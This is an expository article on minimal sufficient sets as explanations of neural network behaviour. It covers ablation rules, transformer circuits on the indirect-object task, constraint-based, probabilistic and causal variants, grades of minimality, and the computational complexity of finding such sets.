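# Minimal sufficient sets as explanations of neural network behaviour, and whether they hold across contexts

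## What it means for a set of features to be sufficient and minimal

A sufficient-set explanation of a neural network is a small group of its inputs or internal components that is enough on its own to produce some part of the network's behaviour. For an image classifier, the group might be a patch of pixels that, when held fixed, keeps the label the same while the rest of the image changes. For a language model, it might be a few dozen internal components that still complete a certain kind of sentence correctly after a researcher switches off the others. These explanations are appealing because a person can study a short list of components but cannot follow every part of a large network at once.

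The idea is older than neural networks. Logicians have long looked for the prime implicants of a formula, which are the minimal sets of conditions that guarantee it is true. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses them as the basis for a theory of the reasons behind a classifier's decisions. Researchers who study the internals of language models reached a similar idea by switching off components and checking what behaviour remained. The same terms can describe both approaches. A unit is an input feature, a component, a connection or a neuron, depending on what the set consists of. The kept set is the group of units that stay unchanged while all the others vary.

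### The four parts of a sufficiency claim

In full, the claim runs: the set S preserves behaviour B, within tolerance t, on inputs D, when everything outside S follows replacement rule R. To test it, take an input x from D, leave the units in S at the values they have on x, give every other unit a value that R allows, and compare the new output with the original one. S is sufficient if B never shifts by more than t, whichever x and whichever allowed values one picks. (Many experiments settle for a small shift on average, which is a weaker claim.)

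*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a sufficient group of internal parts in this way. There, D is a continuous region of inputs, R is a fixed list of replacement values, and the tolerance is a number δ. For input features, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) takes D to be a single input and B to be the predicted class, and lets the features outside S take any values within a set distance of the original.

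Their toy network has three inputs and two classes. At the input (0, 1, 1), it gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it predicts class 2. If the second and third features stay at 1 while the first varies from 0 to 1, a hidden neuron that weights the three features by 2, 2 and 1 has a value between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges forward to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The lowest possible score for class 2 is higher than the highest for class 1, so the second and third features are sufficient. The calculation does not show that they are sufficient when the first feature is outside the interval from 0 to 1.

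A smaller example shows why D and R must be stated. Let f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), where each variable is 0 or 1, and suppose R allows the variables outside the kept set to take any values. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and {x1} is sufficient because f is 1 whenever x1 is 1. At the input (0, 1, 1) the output is also 1, but {x1} is not sufficient, because with x1 kept at 0 the output depends entirely on x2 and x3. The claim that {x1} is sufficient is therefore neither true nor false until D is specified.

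Whether a set is sufficient also depends on the replacement rule R. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1) and only x2 is kept. If R sets the other variables to 0, the output falls to 0, so {x2} is not sufficient. If R sets them to 1, perhaps because 1 is their usual value, the output doesn't change, so {x2} is sufficient, and so is the empty set. The inputs and the replacement rule together form the context of a claim, and a result from one context has to be tested again in another. Some definitions require the output to be preserved for nearly all the values R allows, rather than all of them, which makes sufficiency a matter of probability.

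Researchers also have to choose how much D should cover. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish local sufficiency, over a finite set of known inputs, from global sufficiency, over every possible input. Most work on language models tests sufficiency over a range between these two. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) is typical. It judges a set on a task, meaning a distribution of prompts, and measures how much accuracy the model keeps across that distribution.

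### Minimal is not the same as smallest

The whole network is always a sufficient set, as Adolfi and colleagues point out, because keeping every unit changes nothing. Minimality is what makes the explanation informative. A sufficient set is minimal when none of its proper subsets is sufficient. This is the usual definition, though looser and stricter ones exist.

The table lists the non-empty subsets of variables for f at (1, 1, 1). For sufficiency, the variables outside the set may take any values. The last column gives the result of the reverse test, where the variables in the set are changed to 0 and the others stay at 1.

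| Set | Sufficient? | Minimal? | Output when the set is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | yes | yes | 1 |
| {x2} | no | – | 1 |
| {x3} | no | – | 1 |
| {x2, x3} | yes | yes | 1 |
| {x1, x2} | yes | no | 0 |
| {x1, x3} | yes | no | 0 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | yes | no | 0 |

There are two minimal sufficient sets, {x1} and {x2, x3}. The second is twice the size of the first, but it is still minimal because removing either variable makes it insufficient. Finding one minimal set therefore does not show that it is the smallest or the only one.

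Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate minimality with a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if one disk and the CPU fail together. Power failure alone is a minimal cause, and so is the failure of both disks. The failure of the power supply and one disk also involves two components, but it is not minimal because the power failure is enough by itself. An engineer who wants to prevent the next outage needs to know all the minimal causes, not just the shortest one.

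In this example, if a set of faults brings the server down, so does any larger set that contains it. Sufficiency with this property is called monotone. Tsui and colleagues note that sufficiency may not be monotone inside neural networks, because one component can interfere with another, so adding a unit to a sufficient set can make it insufficient.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A set is necessary when removing it damages the behaviour. The last column of the table shows the results of this test. Neither minimal sufficient set is necessary, because x1 and the pair x2, x3 can each produce the output without the other. At the input (0, 1, 1), x2 is necessary but not sufficient. Setting it to 0 turns the output to 0, but x2 cannot produce the original output without x3.

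Darwiche and Hirth call a single feature necessary when it appears in every sufficient reason, their term for a minimal sufficient set. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His two sufficient reasons for admission are {exam, previous application} and {exam, work experience}. The exam is in both, so it is necessary. At (1, 1, 1), the sets {x1} and {x2, x3} have no member in common, so no single variable is necessary.

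Minimal sufficient sets differ from the minimal sets of features that would have had to change for the output to change. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) calls the latter "necessary reasons", and they match what others call contrastive explanations. For f at (1, 1, 1), they are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, neither of which is a minimal sufficient set. Even for a function of three variables, then, someone who wants to know what produces a behaviour should expect a different answer from someone who wants to know how to stop it.

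### The same claim inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its main components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. These components pass information to each other through a running sum called the residual stream. An early article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes the stream as something every layer reads from and writes to. As Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the token embeddings enter the stream first, then each head and MLP block reads the stream, computes an output and adds it back. Because the outputs accumulate, a component can affect any later one, not only those in the next layer.

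This gives a graph whose nodes are components, with a connection wherever one component's output can reach another. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the part responsible for a behaviour. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still widely used in interpretability research, has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) counts 32,491 possible connections in its graph. A kept set may consist of nodes or connections. Replacing a node's output changes what every later component reads from that node, while replacing a connection changes it for only one of them.

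Many experiments use the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher raw score, or logit, than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56. They also traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task by hand.

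A clean prompt elicits the behaviour, while a corrupted prompt resembles it but lacks the feature the behaviour depends on. For IOI, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence pattern but used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, and the replacement rule determines what goes in its place. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the unit's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resampling ablation, also called interchange ablation or activation patching, substitutes the unit's output on another prompt, often the corrupted one.

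These rules remove different information. Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average as a baseline. Mean and resampling ablation delete only what varies across the reference prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, and the task depends on that repetition. An average over IOI prompts would have preserved this information, so Wang and colleagues averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names instead. Mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling ablation averages the effects of many separate insertions, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains.

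Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of ablation can determine whether a connection belongs in a circuit. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly because a compiler had written its weights. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit can leave out this connection under resampling ablation, because the replacement value contains the same positions. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit must then include the connection. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

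The effect is just as visible in larger models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits with resampling ablation. Under mean ablation, its circuits for the docstring task score 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. The paper plausibly suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when a test replaces more of the graph.

Inside a network, as with f, a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean run to find what is necessary, from denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run to find what is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two components can produce the output, denoising one restores it, but noising one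 has no effect because the other still works. If the output needs both, noising one disrupts it, but denoising one doesn't restore it.

"Sufficient to restore" is a weaker property than the four-part claim. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize", though the neuron could not have computed that output without the head. Testing the full claim requires running the clean prompt, noising everything outside the set and checking that the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this test for confirming a proposed circuit, with prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions.

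Real circuits contain such alternatives. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues sorted connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", whose inputs contribute separately. Cutting one connection of an AND gate did about as much damage as cutting two, while cutting one connection of an OR gate did little. They argue that the smallest set of connections that best matches the full model therefore keeps every AND and adder connection but only one from each OR gate, and which one it keeps is arbitrary.

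### Comparing two sets

When two searches return different sets, the usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of units the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 together contain 140 distinct connections, so their index is 60/140, or 0.43. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. Differences in size also lower the index, so a circuit of 50 connections that lies inside one of 100 scores only 0.5. The index depends only on which units the sets contain, so {x1} and {x2, x3} score 0 although each is sufficient for the same output at the same input.

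## Deciding which values the other input features may take

When the units are input features, researchers mostly use one of four rules for the values of features outside the kept set. These features may take every possible value, every value close to the original, only combinations that can occur together, or values drawn at random from a distribution. A single prediction can therefore have several conflicting explanations, each correct under its own rule.

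### Every possible value

Under the strictest rule, S is sufficient for the prediction at x if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same prediction. Shih, Choi and Darwiche studied minimal sets of this kind for Bayesian network classifiers in 2018, calling them prime implicant explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues computed them for neural networks in 2019, and much of the later literature calls them abductive explanations. Darwiche and Hirth call them sufficient reasons. A continuous feature outside S may take any value from its lowest possible value to its highest, as in the definition that *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives for neural networks.

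Under this rule, no change to the features outside a sufficient set can alter the prediction. Sufficiency is also monotone. Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* that if fixing some features settles the prediction, fixing more cannot change it. A researcher can therefore confirm that a sufficient set is minimal by removing each feature in turn and checking that the remaining features are not sufficient, without testing every smaller subset.

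Béjar and colleagues also describe a duality between minimal sufficient sets and contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change would alter the prediction. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets {x1} and {x2, x3} each overlap with both contrastive explanations, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

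Abductive explanations can be much larger than those from other methods. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares them with its own method on a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The abductive explanations typically covered large connected regions of the digit. *EXP-CAM*'s method kept only about 1–2% of the pixels while preserving both the label and the classifier's confidence. *EXP-CAM* presents its smaller sets as more faithful, but the comparison is uneven. Abductive explanations need their extra pixels to guarantee the label whatever values the other pixels take, and the smaller sets don't provide that guarantee.

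### Every value close to the original

A common compromise, as in the toy network of Bassan and colleagues, is to let the other features vary only within a fixed radius of the original input. *FAME* (2026) allows any chosen region around the input and uses bounds that overestimate the range of the network's outputs. If the prediction holds across the overestimated range, it also holds across the actual range, so every set the method returns is sufficient. The set may still contain features that an exact calculation could drop.

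The radius affects how informative the explanation is. Shrinking it can turn insufficient sets into sufficient ones, but never the reverse. If the network is continuous and the input isn't exactly on the border between two classes, the prediction stays the same everywhere within a small enough radius, so even the empty set is sufficient. A short explanation may therefore result more from a small radius than from any property of the network.

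### Only values that respect known constraints

Some combinations of values never occur, and leaving them out of the test can shorten an explanation. Suppose x2 and x3 always take the same value. Then {x2} is sufficient for f at (1, 1, 1), because x2 = 1 guarantees x3 = 1, and {x3} is sufficient for the same reason.

However, Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that this fix can produce superfluous or redundant explanations. In one example, a classifier outputs 1 exactly when feature a is 0, and a constraint rules out a = 1 together with b = 0. At the input (0, 0), the set {b} is sufficient because b = 0 forces a to be 0. Cooper and Amgoud call this explanation superfluous because the classifier doesn't use b. In another example, a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both {woman} and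 {pregnant} are minimal sufficient sets, but {pregnant} is redundant because {woman} already covers everyone it applies to.

The number of such explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, a classifier might take eleven binary features and output the value of the eleventh, which is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are 1. If all eleven are 1, any five of the first ten form a minimal sufficient set. That gives 252 sets that omit the only feature the classifier uses, plus one set containing just that feature.

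Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard a sufficient set if another sufficient set covers all the same possible inputs and others besides. {woman} covers every case that {pregnant} does and more, so only {woman} remains. In the example with eleven features, the set containing the eleventh feature covers every input with output 1, and each of the 252 others covers only some of them, so only that set remains of the 253. If several explanations cover exactly the same inputs, the strictest version of the definition keeps one of them.

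As that last step shows, the remedy is limited when two features always match each other. Explanations based on either feature then have the same coverage, so the definition may keep the one that the classifier ignores. This is because coverage depends on which inputs are possible, not on how the classifier computes its output.

The comparison also makes the computation harder. A single input that agrees on S but gets a different prediction is enough to refute an ordinary sufficiency claim. Confirming a coverage-based explanation requires ruling out every rival set with wider coverage, and each rival may need its own search. The task goes from co-NP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder.

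Cooper and Amgoud propose versions of these explanations that take less computation because they check only the inputs in a dataset. With m inputs and n features, testing whether a set is sufficient takes time proportional to mn, and the method works even if nobody can inspect the classifier. However, the explanations hold only for that dataset. In one example, the classifier computes (f1 AND f2) OR (f3 AND f4), and {f1} counts as sufficient because the sample of six inputs never combines f1 = 1 with f2 = 0.

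Such explanations can also contradict each other. Suppose a mouse counts as a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and an eagle counts as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Each explanation may hold throughout a dataset that contains no platypus, but a platypus does both, so the two explanations cannot both be right.

### Values drawn from a distribution

The rules so far let a single rare exception defeat a set. A probabilistic rule tolerates some exceptions. For an input x, S is δ-sufficient if

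P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where z is an input drawn from a chosen distribution and the condition restricts the draw to inputs that agree with x on S. If every input has some chance of occurring, δ = 1 gives back the strictest rule.

For the three-variable function at (1, 1, 1), keep only x2 and let x1 be a fair bit, independent of the others. The output changes only if x1 and x3 are both 0. The probability of the same output is therefore 1 − 0.5 × P(x3 = 0 | x2 = 1), which depends on how often x3 is 1 when x2 is:

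| P(x3 = 1 given x2 = 1) | Probability of the same output | Sufficient at δ = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | no |

If x2 is also a fair bit, the empty set scores about 0.75 in the first row, so {x2} is a minimal explanation there at δ = 0.9. The explanation fails in the other two rows, although the network is the same. Whether a set is δ-sufficient therefore depends on both the network and the distribution, so anyone who uses the set on new data needs to know whether the distribution has changed.

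#### Keeping more features can lower the score

Probabilistic sufficiency is not monotone. Let g be a function of two fair, independent bits a and b that is 0 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and suppose we want to explain its output of 1 at (1, 1). If neither bit is kept, three of the four inputs give 1, so the empty set scores 0.75. If only a is kept, the output equals b, so the score falls to 0.5. If both bits are kept, the score is 1. At δ = 0.7, the empty set is therefore sufficient, {a} is not, and {a, b} is sufficient again.

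This makes minimality harder to check. Suppose that h is 1 when two independent bits agree, that each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, and that the input is (1, 1). Keeping both bits scores 1, keeping either one scores 0.1, and keeping neither scores 0.82. At δ = 0.8, someone who removes one bit at a time will conclude that both are needed, although the empty set is sufficient.

#### One input or all of them

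Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that the problem disappears if the score is an average over inputs. A local δ-sufficient reason concerns a single input x, as in the formula above. For a global one, they compute the same probability for every x, average the results over the distribution and require the average to be at least δ. For g, the two scores are:

| Kept set | Local score at (1, 1) | Global score |
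|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| {a} | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| {b} | 1 | 0.75 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 1 |

Keeping a is unhelpful at (1, 1), but it determines the output when a is 0, and the average includes both cases. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that keeping another feature never lowers the global score, whatever the distribution. For binary features and two classes, fix the values of the features already kept. Let p be the probability that the new feature is 1, and let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities of output 1 when the new feature is 1 and when it is 0. The gain from keeping the new feature is 2p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)², which cannot be negative. For g, adding a to the empty set raises the score by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125, from 0.625 to 0.75.

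If the features are also independent, the global score is supermodular, which means a feature adds at least as much to the score of a larger kept set as to the score of a smaller one inside it. In the table, a adds 0.125 to the score of the empty set and 0.25 to the score of {b}.

Bassan, Huang and Katz show that monotonicity lets one find a minimal global set in polynomial time when the distribution is given by the frequencies in a dataset. This holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Finding a minimal local set for a neural network is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

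A globally sufficient set may still predict the output poorly at individual inputs. At δ = 0.7, {a} is globally sufficient for g, yet at (1, 1) it predicts the output no better than a coin toss. If a dataset is used as the distribution and only one row matches the kept values, the set automatically scores 1 for that row. With finely measured continuous features, a single kept feature may be enough to pick out a row, so a high score may show only that the data are sparse.

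With δ = 1, a global set has to preserve the output for every input and every change to the other features. The only minimal set that does this consists of all the features that ever affect the output. For the three-variable function it is {x1, x2, x3}, which includes every input and so explains nothing. Below δ = 1, there can be more than one minimal global set. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that for a majority vote among n fair bits, the number of these sets grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n at a suitable δ.

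There is still little evidence about how useful global sets are in practice. In *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, Yang (2026) describes earlier work on them as purely theoretical and plans to compute them for decision trees and other models. Yang also notes that plain random sampling performs poorly when the relevant events are rare.

### When one feature causes another

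Constraints and distributions describe which feature values go together, but not which features cause which. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) adds this information with a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each feature's value from the features that directly cause it and a background term. Changing one feature then changes the features that depend on it.

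One approach explains predictions with actual causes, a concept from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause if changing its values would alter the prediction while some other features stay at their actual values and the rest follow the causal model's equations. No smaller part of the set may meet this condition.

In one example, a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, with no guarantor and no unsecured exposure, and the network gives a risk of 0.66. Removing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk result. Removing only the negative cashflow doesn't bring the risk below 0.5, because the equations then give this applicant unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure stays at its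 actual value (none), removing the negative cashflow does bring the risk below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

The only minimal sufficient set for this applicant is {negative cashflow, high expenses}. Fixing both features guarantees the high-risk label, whereas each actual cause identifies a change that would remove it. Actual causes are therefore closer to the contrastive explanations of the previous section than to sufficient sets.

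The causal equations change the minimal causes for a second applicant. This person has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but does not have a high income or negative cashflow. The network again predicts high risk. If the features were independent, the minimal causes and the minimal sufficient sets would both be the three possible pairs from income, expenses and exposure. With the equations, income alone is a cause, because changing it also changes features further down the causal chain. Expenses and exposure together are still a cause, provided that cashflow stays at its actual value.

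An exhaustive search is slow. Each feature can be part of the cause, stay at its actual value or follow its equation, which gives up to 3ⁿ combinations for n features. Strobel and colleagues instead assess many combinations at once:

1. They try candidate causes in order of size and skip any that contain a cause already found.
2. For each candidate, they calculate bounds on the network's output over all the ways of treating the remaining features.
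3. If the whole range is high risk, they discard the candidate, and if the whole range is low risk, they accept it as a cause.
4. If the range includes both, they decide how to treat one more feature and calculate the bounds again for each option.

For the first loan applicant, changing income gives an initial range of 0.08 to 1.00, which is inconclusive. After the algorithm splits on cashflow and then on expenses, every range lies at or above 0.5, so income is not a cause.

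On artificial causal models, the new method completed every run with up to 28 features within the 180-second limit, and its median time at 28 features was 34.5 seconds. Brute force completed every run only up to 20 features, where its median time was 92.0 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new method. At 34 features, the new method timed out on every run. Of the 115 runs it completed, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause.

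Strobel and colleagues then removed the causal links between features and repeated the search. It found 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, but recovered only a third of the true minimal ones. Under the causal model, 74.3% of the sets it found did alter the prediction but were larger than necessary, and another 5.0% were spurious, meaning they were not causes.

They also applied the method to a network that flags households in SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme, for review of possible benefit errors. They took the causal model from the federal eligibility rules, under which ten of the 20 features follow from the other ten. Ignoring those links raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious. The case study covers only 11 distinct household profiles, but its causal model is unusually reliable because the regulations state the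 relationships explicitly. In most applications someone would have to estimate the causal model, and any mistakes in it would carry over into the explanations.

### Worst-case guarantees or realistic inputs

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) argue that explanations should ignore unrealistic inputs. They imagine a decision tree that labels small images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels might guarantee the label "0" for every real image of either digit and still fail the worst-case test, because someone could fill the other pixels with an unrelated digit or part of a cat. The explanation must then include extra pixels to rule out images that the tree will never receive. Bassan, Huang and Katz report a similar but more general criticism, that the strictness of worst-case definitions can make explanations too large to be informative.

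To leave out such inputs, Amir and colleagues add a second model that classifies images as realistic or unrealistic, and the prediction has to hold only for the images it accepts. Finding a minimal sufficient set for the decision tree alone takes polynomial time, but adding the second model makes the task NP-hard. Recognising realistic images can be harder than telling a 0 from a 1, and the explanation has to take both models into account. The second model can also wrongly reject a realistic image that would have changed the label, which lets an insufficient set pass the test.

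An advantage of worst-case sets is that they remain sufficient when the data changes. In the example with three variables, {x1} and {x2, x3} are sufficient at (1, 1, 1) in all three rows of the probability table, while {x2} is sufficient in only one. Worst-case sets also account for unusual inputs, which may matter most, for instance when someone chooses them to fool the network.

Sometimes the other values are unknown. Béjar and colleagues consider a decision tree for diagnosing dengue fever when a patient's temperature and count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) are missing. Whatever those two values are, the tree classifies dengue as either likely or very likely. A worst-case explanation identifies which of the known measurements are enough to guarantee that result, without anyone having to guess the missing ones.

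A worst-case test over a wide region is safer for learning what the network itself computes, or for relying on a set when conditions may change, and this justifies accepting a larger set. A test on realistic inputs is suitable for learning how the network behaves for a particular population, provided that the test is repeated when the population changes. Running both tests, where practical, can show whether an explanation depends on a regularity in the data that the network does not enforce. For example, {x2} scores 0.995 on realistic inputs when x3 nearly always matches x2, but it fails the worst-case test.

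## Deciding how small the set must be shown to be

After choosing the inputs, the tolerance and the replacement rule, a researcher must still decide how thoroughly to check that a sufficient set is small. A set is minimal in the usual sense if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. Checking this directly takes a lot of computation, since a set of 20 units has more than a million proper subsets, and many researchers settle for a weaker guarantee. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, of which the usual sense is the second strongest.

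### Four grades

Their example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six units. It combines the units with XOR (written ⊕), so the output is 1 when an odd number of units are 1.

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v6 | always 0 |

Because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the full network outputs x2. The replacement rule gives removed units the value 0, and a set is sufficient only if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 possible sets, 16 are sufficient.

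| Grade | What must make the set insufficient | Example | Sets that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular unit | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single unit | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any unit or group of units | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | (no sufficient set has fewer units) | {v1} | 1 |

The full set is quasi-minimal because removing v1 changes the output to 0. It isn't locally minimal, since removing v6 doesn't change the output. Hadad and colleagues use {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their quasi-minimal example, but that set is also locally minimal, because removing either v2 or v3 changes the output to x1 ⊕ x2, and removing either v4 or v5 changes it to x1.

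The set {v1, v2, v3} outputs x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2. Removing v1 leaves 0, and removing v2 or v3 leaves x1 ⊕ x2, so removing any single unit changes the output. But removing v2 and v3 together still leaves x2, so the set is not subset-minimal. The set {v2, v4} outputs x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, while v2 alone outputs x1 and v4 alone outputs x1 ⊕ x2. It is subset-minimal, although v1 alone also outputs x2.

In a quasi-minimal circuit, one identified unit matters, but the rest may be unnecessary. Local minimality rules out units that could be removed singly, but not groups that could be removed together, such as four of the units in the five-unit set. In a subset-minimal set, every unit has a role in that particular set. Only cardinal minimality supports a statement about the network such as "this behaviour needs at least ten heads".

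### The cost of each grade

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal set with very few tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. Adolfi and colleagues put the units in an order and remove the first half. If the remaining units are sufficient, they remove more, and otherwise they put some back, until they find a unit whose removal makes the set insufficient.

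A greedy pass tests each unit once and removes it if the remaining set is sufficient, so n units take n tests. In the XOR network, this removes v6 and returns the other five units, whatever the order, because it never tries removing v2 and v3 together. The binary search can do better, depending on the order. From v6 to v1, it removes three units at once and returns {v1, v2, v3} after two tests, but in the opposite order it returns all six.

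One greedy pass does not guarantee even local minimality. Suppose unit b interferes with unit c, unit a cancels the interference, and c is sufficient alone. A pass in the order a, b, c keeps a, because b is still present, and then removes b. It returns {a, c}, although a is unnecessary once b is gone. Repeating the pass until no unit can be removed fixes this, but takes up to n(n + 1)/2 tests.

For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, the three procedures would take about 15 tests, 32,491 tests and, in the worst case, 528 million tests.

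### When removing one unit at a time is enough

If sufficiency is monotone, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal. Suppose a locally minimal set C contained a smaller sufficient set S. Removing a unit of C that is not in S would leave a set that still contains S and is therefore sufficient by monotonicity, which contradicts local minimality. Monotonicity also makes a single greedy pass enough to find such a set, because a unit that cannot be removed early in the pass cannot be removed later, when fewer units remain.

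The XOR network is not monotone, because {v1} is sufficient, {v1, v2} is not, and {v1, v2, v3} is again. Input features are monotone under the worst-case rules of the previous section, but circuits need extra conditions. Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a test in which the circuit must match the network on every input in one region, while the removed units take any values they have on inputs in a second region. The second region must contain the first, and the units' values must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if one input in the second region gives some units certain values, and another input there gives other units certain values, a single input in that region must give both. Adding a unit to the kept set then only replaces a range of allowed values with one value from that range, so it adds no new tests.

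Researchers cannot take closure for granted, because units in trained networks are often correlated. Suppose both regions contain all four inputs to the XOR network, and the removed units all take their values from any one of those inputs. Then {v1} is sufficient, because v2 and v3 cancel each other on every input, and so do v4 and v5. But {v1, v2} is not sufficient, because v2 keeps its value from the original input while v3 may take its value from a different one, so the two may not cancel. Closure fails here because v2 and v3 never differ on the same input. Allowing every combination of unit values would restore monotonicity, but the smallest sufficient set would grow from one unit to five.

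### Finding the smallest set from what breaks the network

Monotonicity also helps in the search for a cardinally minimal set. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of units that shares at least one unit with every sufficient set. When sufficiency is monotone, the blocking sets are exactly the groups whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. Any set that includes at least one unit from every blocking set is then sufficient, because if it were not, the units outside it would form a blocking set with which it shares no units.

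The smallest sufficient set is therefore the smallest set that includes a unit from every blocking set. This is Béjar and colleagues' duality for input features, with blocking sets in place of contrastive explanations. In the earlier example of x1 OR (x2 AND x3), x1 belongs to both contrastive explanations, so {x1} is the smallest sufficient set.

The resulting algorithm works from small blocking sets upwards:

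1. Remove each single unit from the full network, then each pair, then each group of three, and record which removals break the behaviour.
2. Use a solver to find the smallest set that includes a unit from every recorded group.
3. Test that set. If it is sufficient, no smaller sufficient set exists. If not, its size is still a lower bound, and recording larger groups can raise the bound.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with 34 neurons, using 50 images and groups of up to three neurons. That allows up to 6,579 removals per image, though the tests can run in parallel. Some of the sets from the greedy pass were as small as the lower bound, so in those cases the greedy pass had already found a smallest set. The binary search was fastest but left larger sets. In one run the method returned the empty set, because the output stayed within the tolerance with no neurons kept,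 and they excluded that run. The lower bound is valid only if sufficiency is monotone, and nesting the two regions, which they did because their proof requires it, does not ensure this on its own.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

For input features, the difficulty depends on the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared models with binary features under the rule that features outside the set may take any value. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network of fully connected layers.

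| Model | Checking a given set | Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether some choice works in every possible case. Here the choice is a set of features, and the cases are the values the other features can take. Researchers believe that the hardest problems in this class would remain hard even with an instant solver for NP problems.

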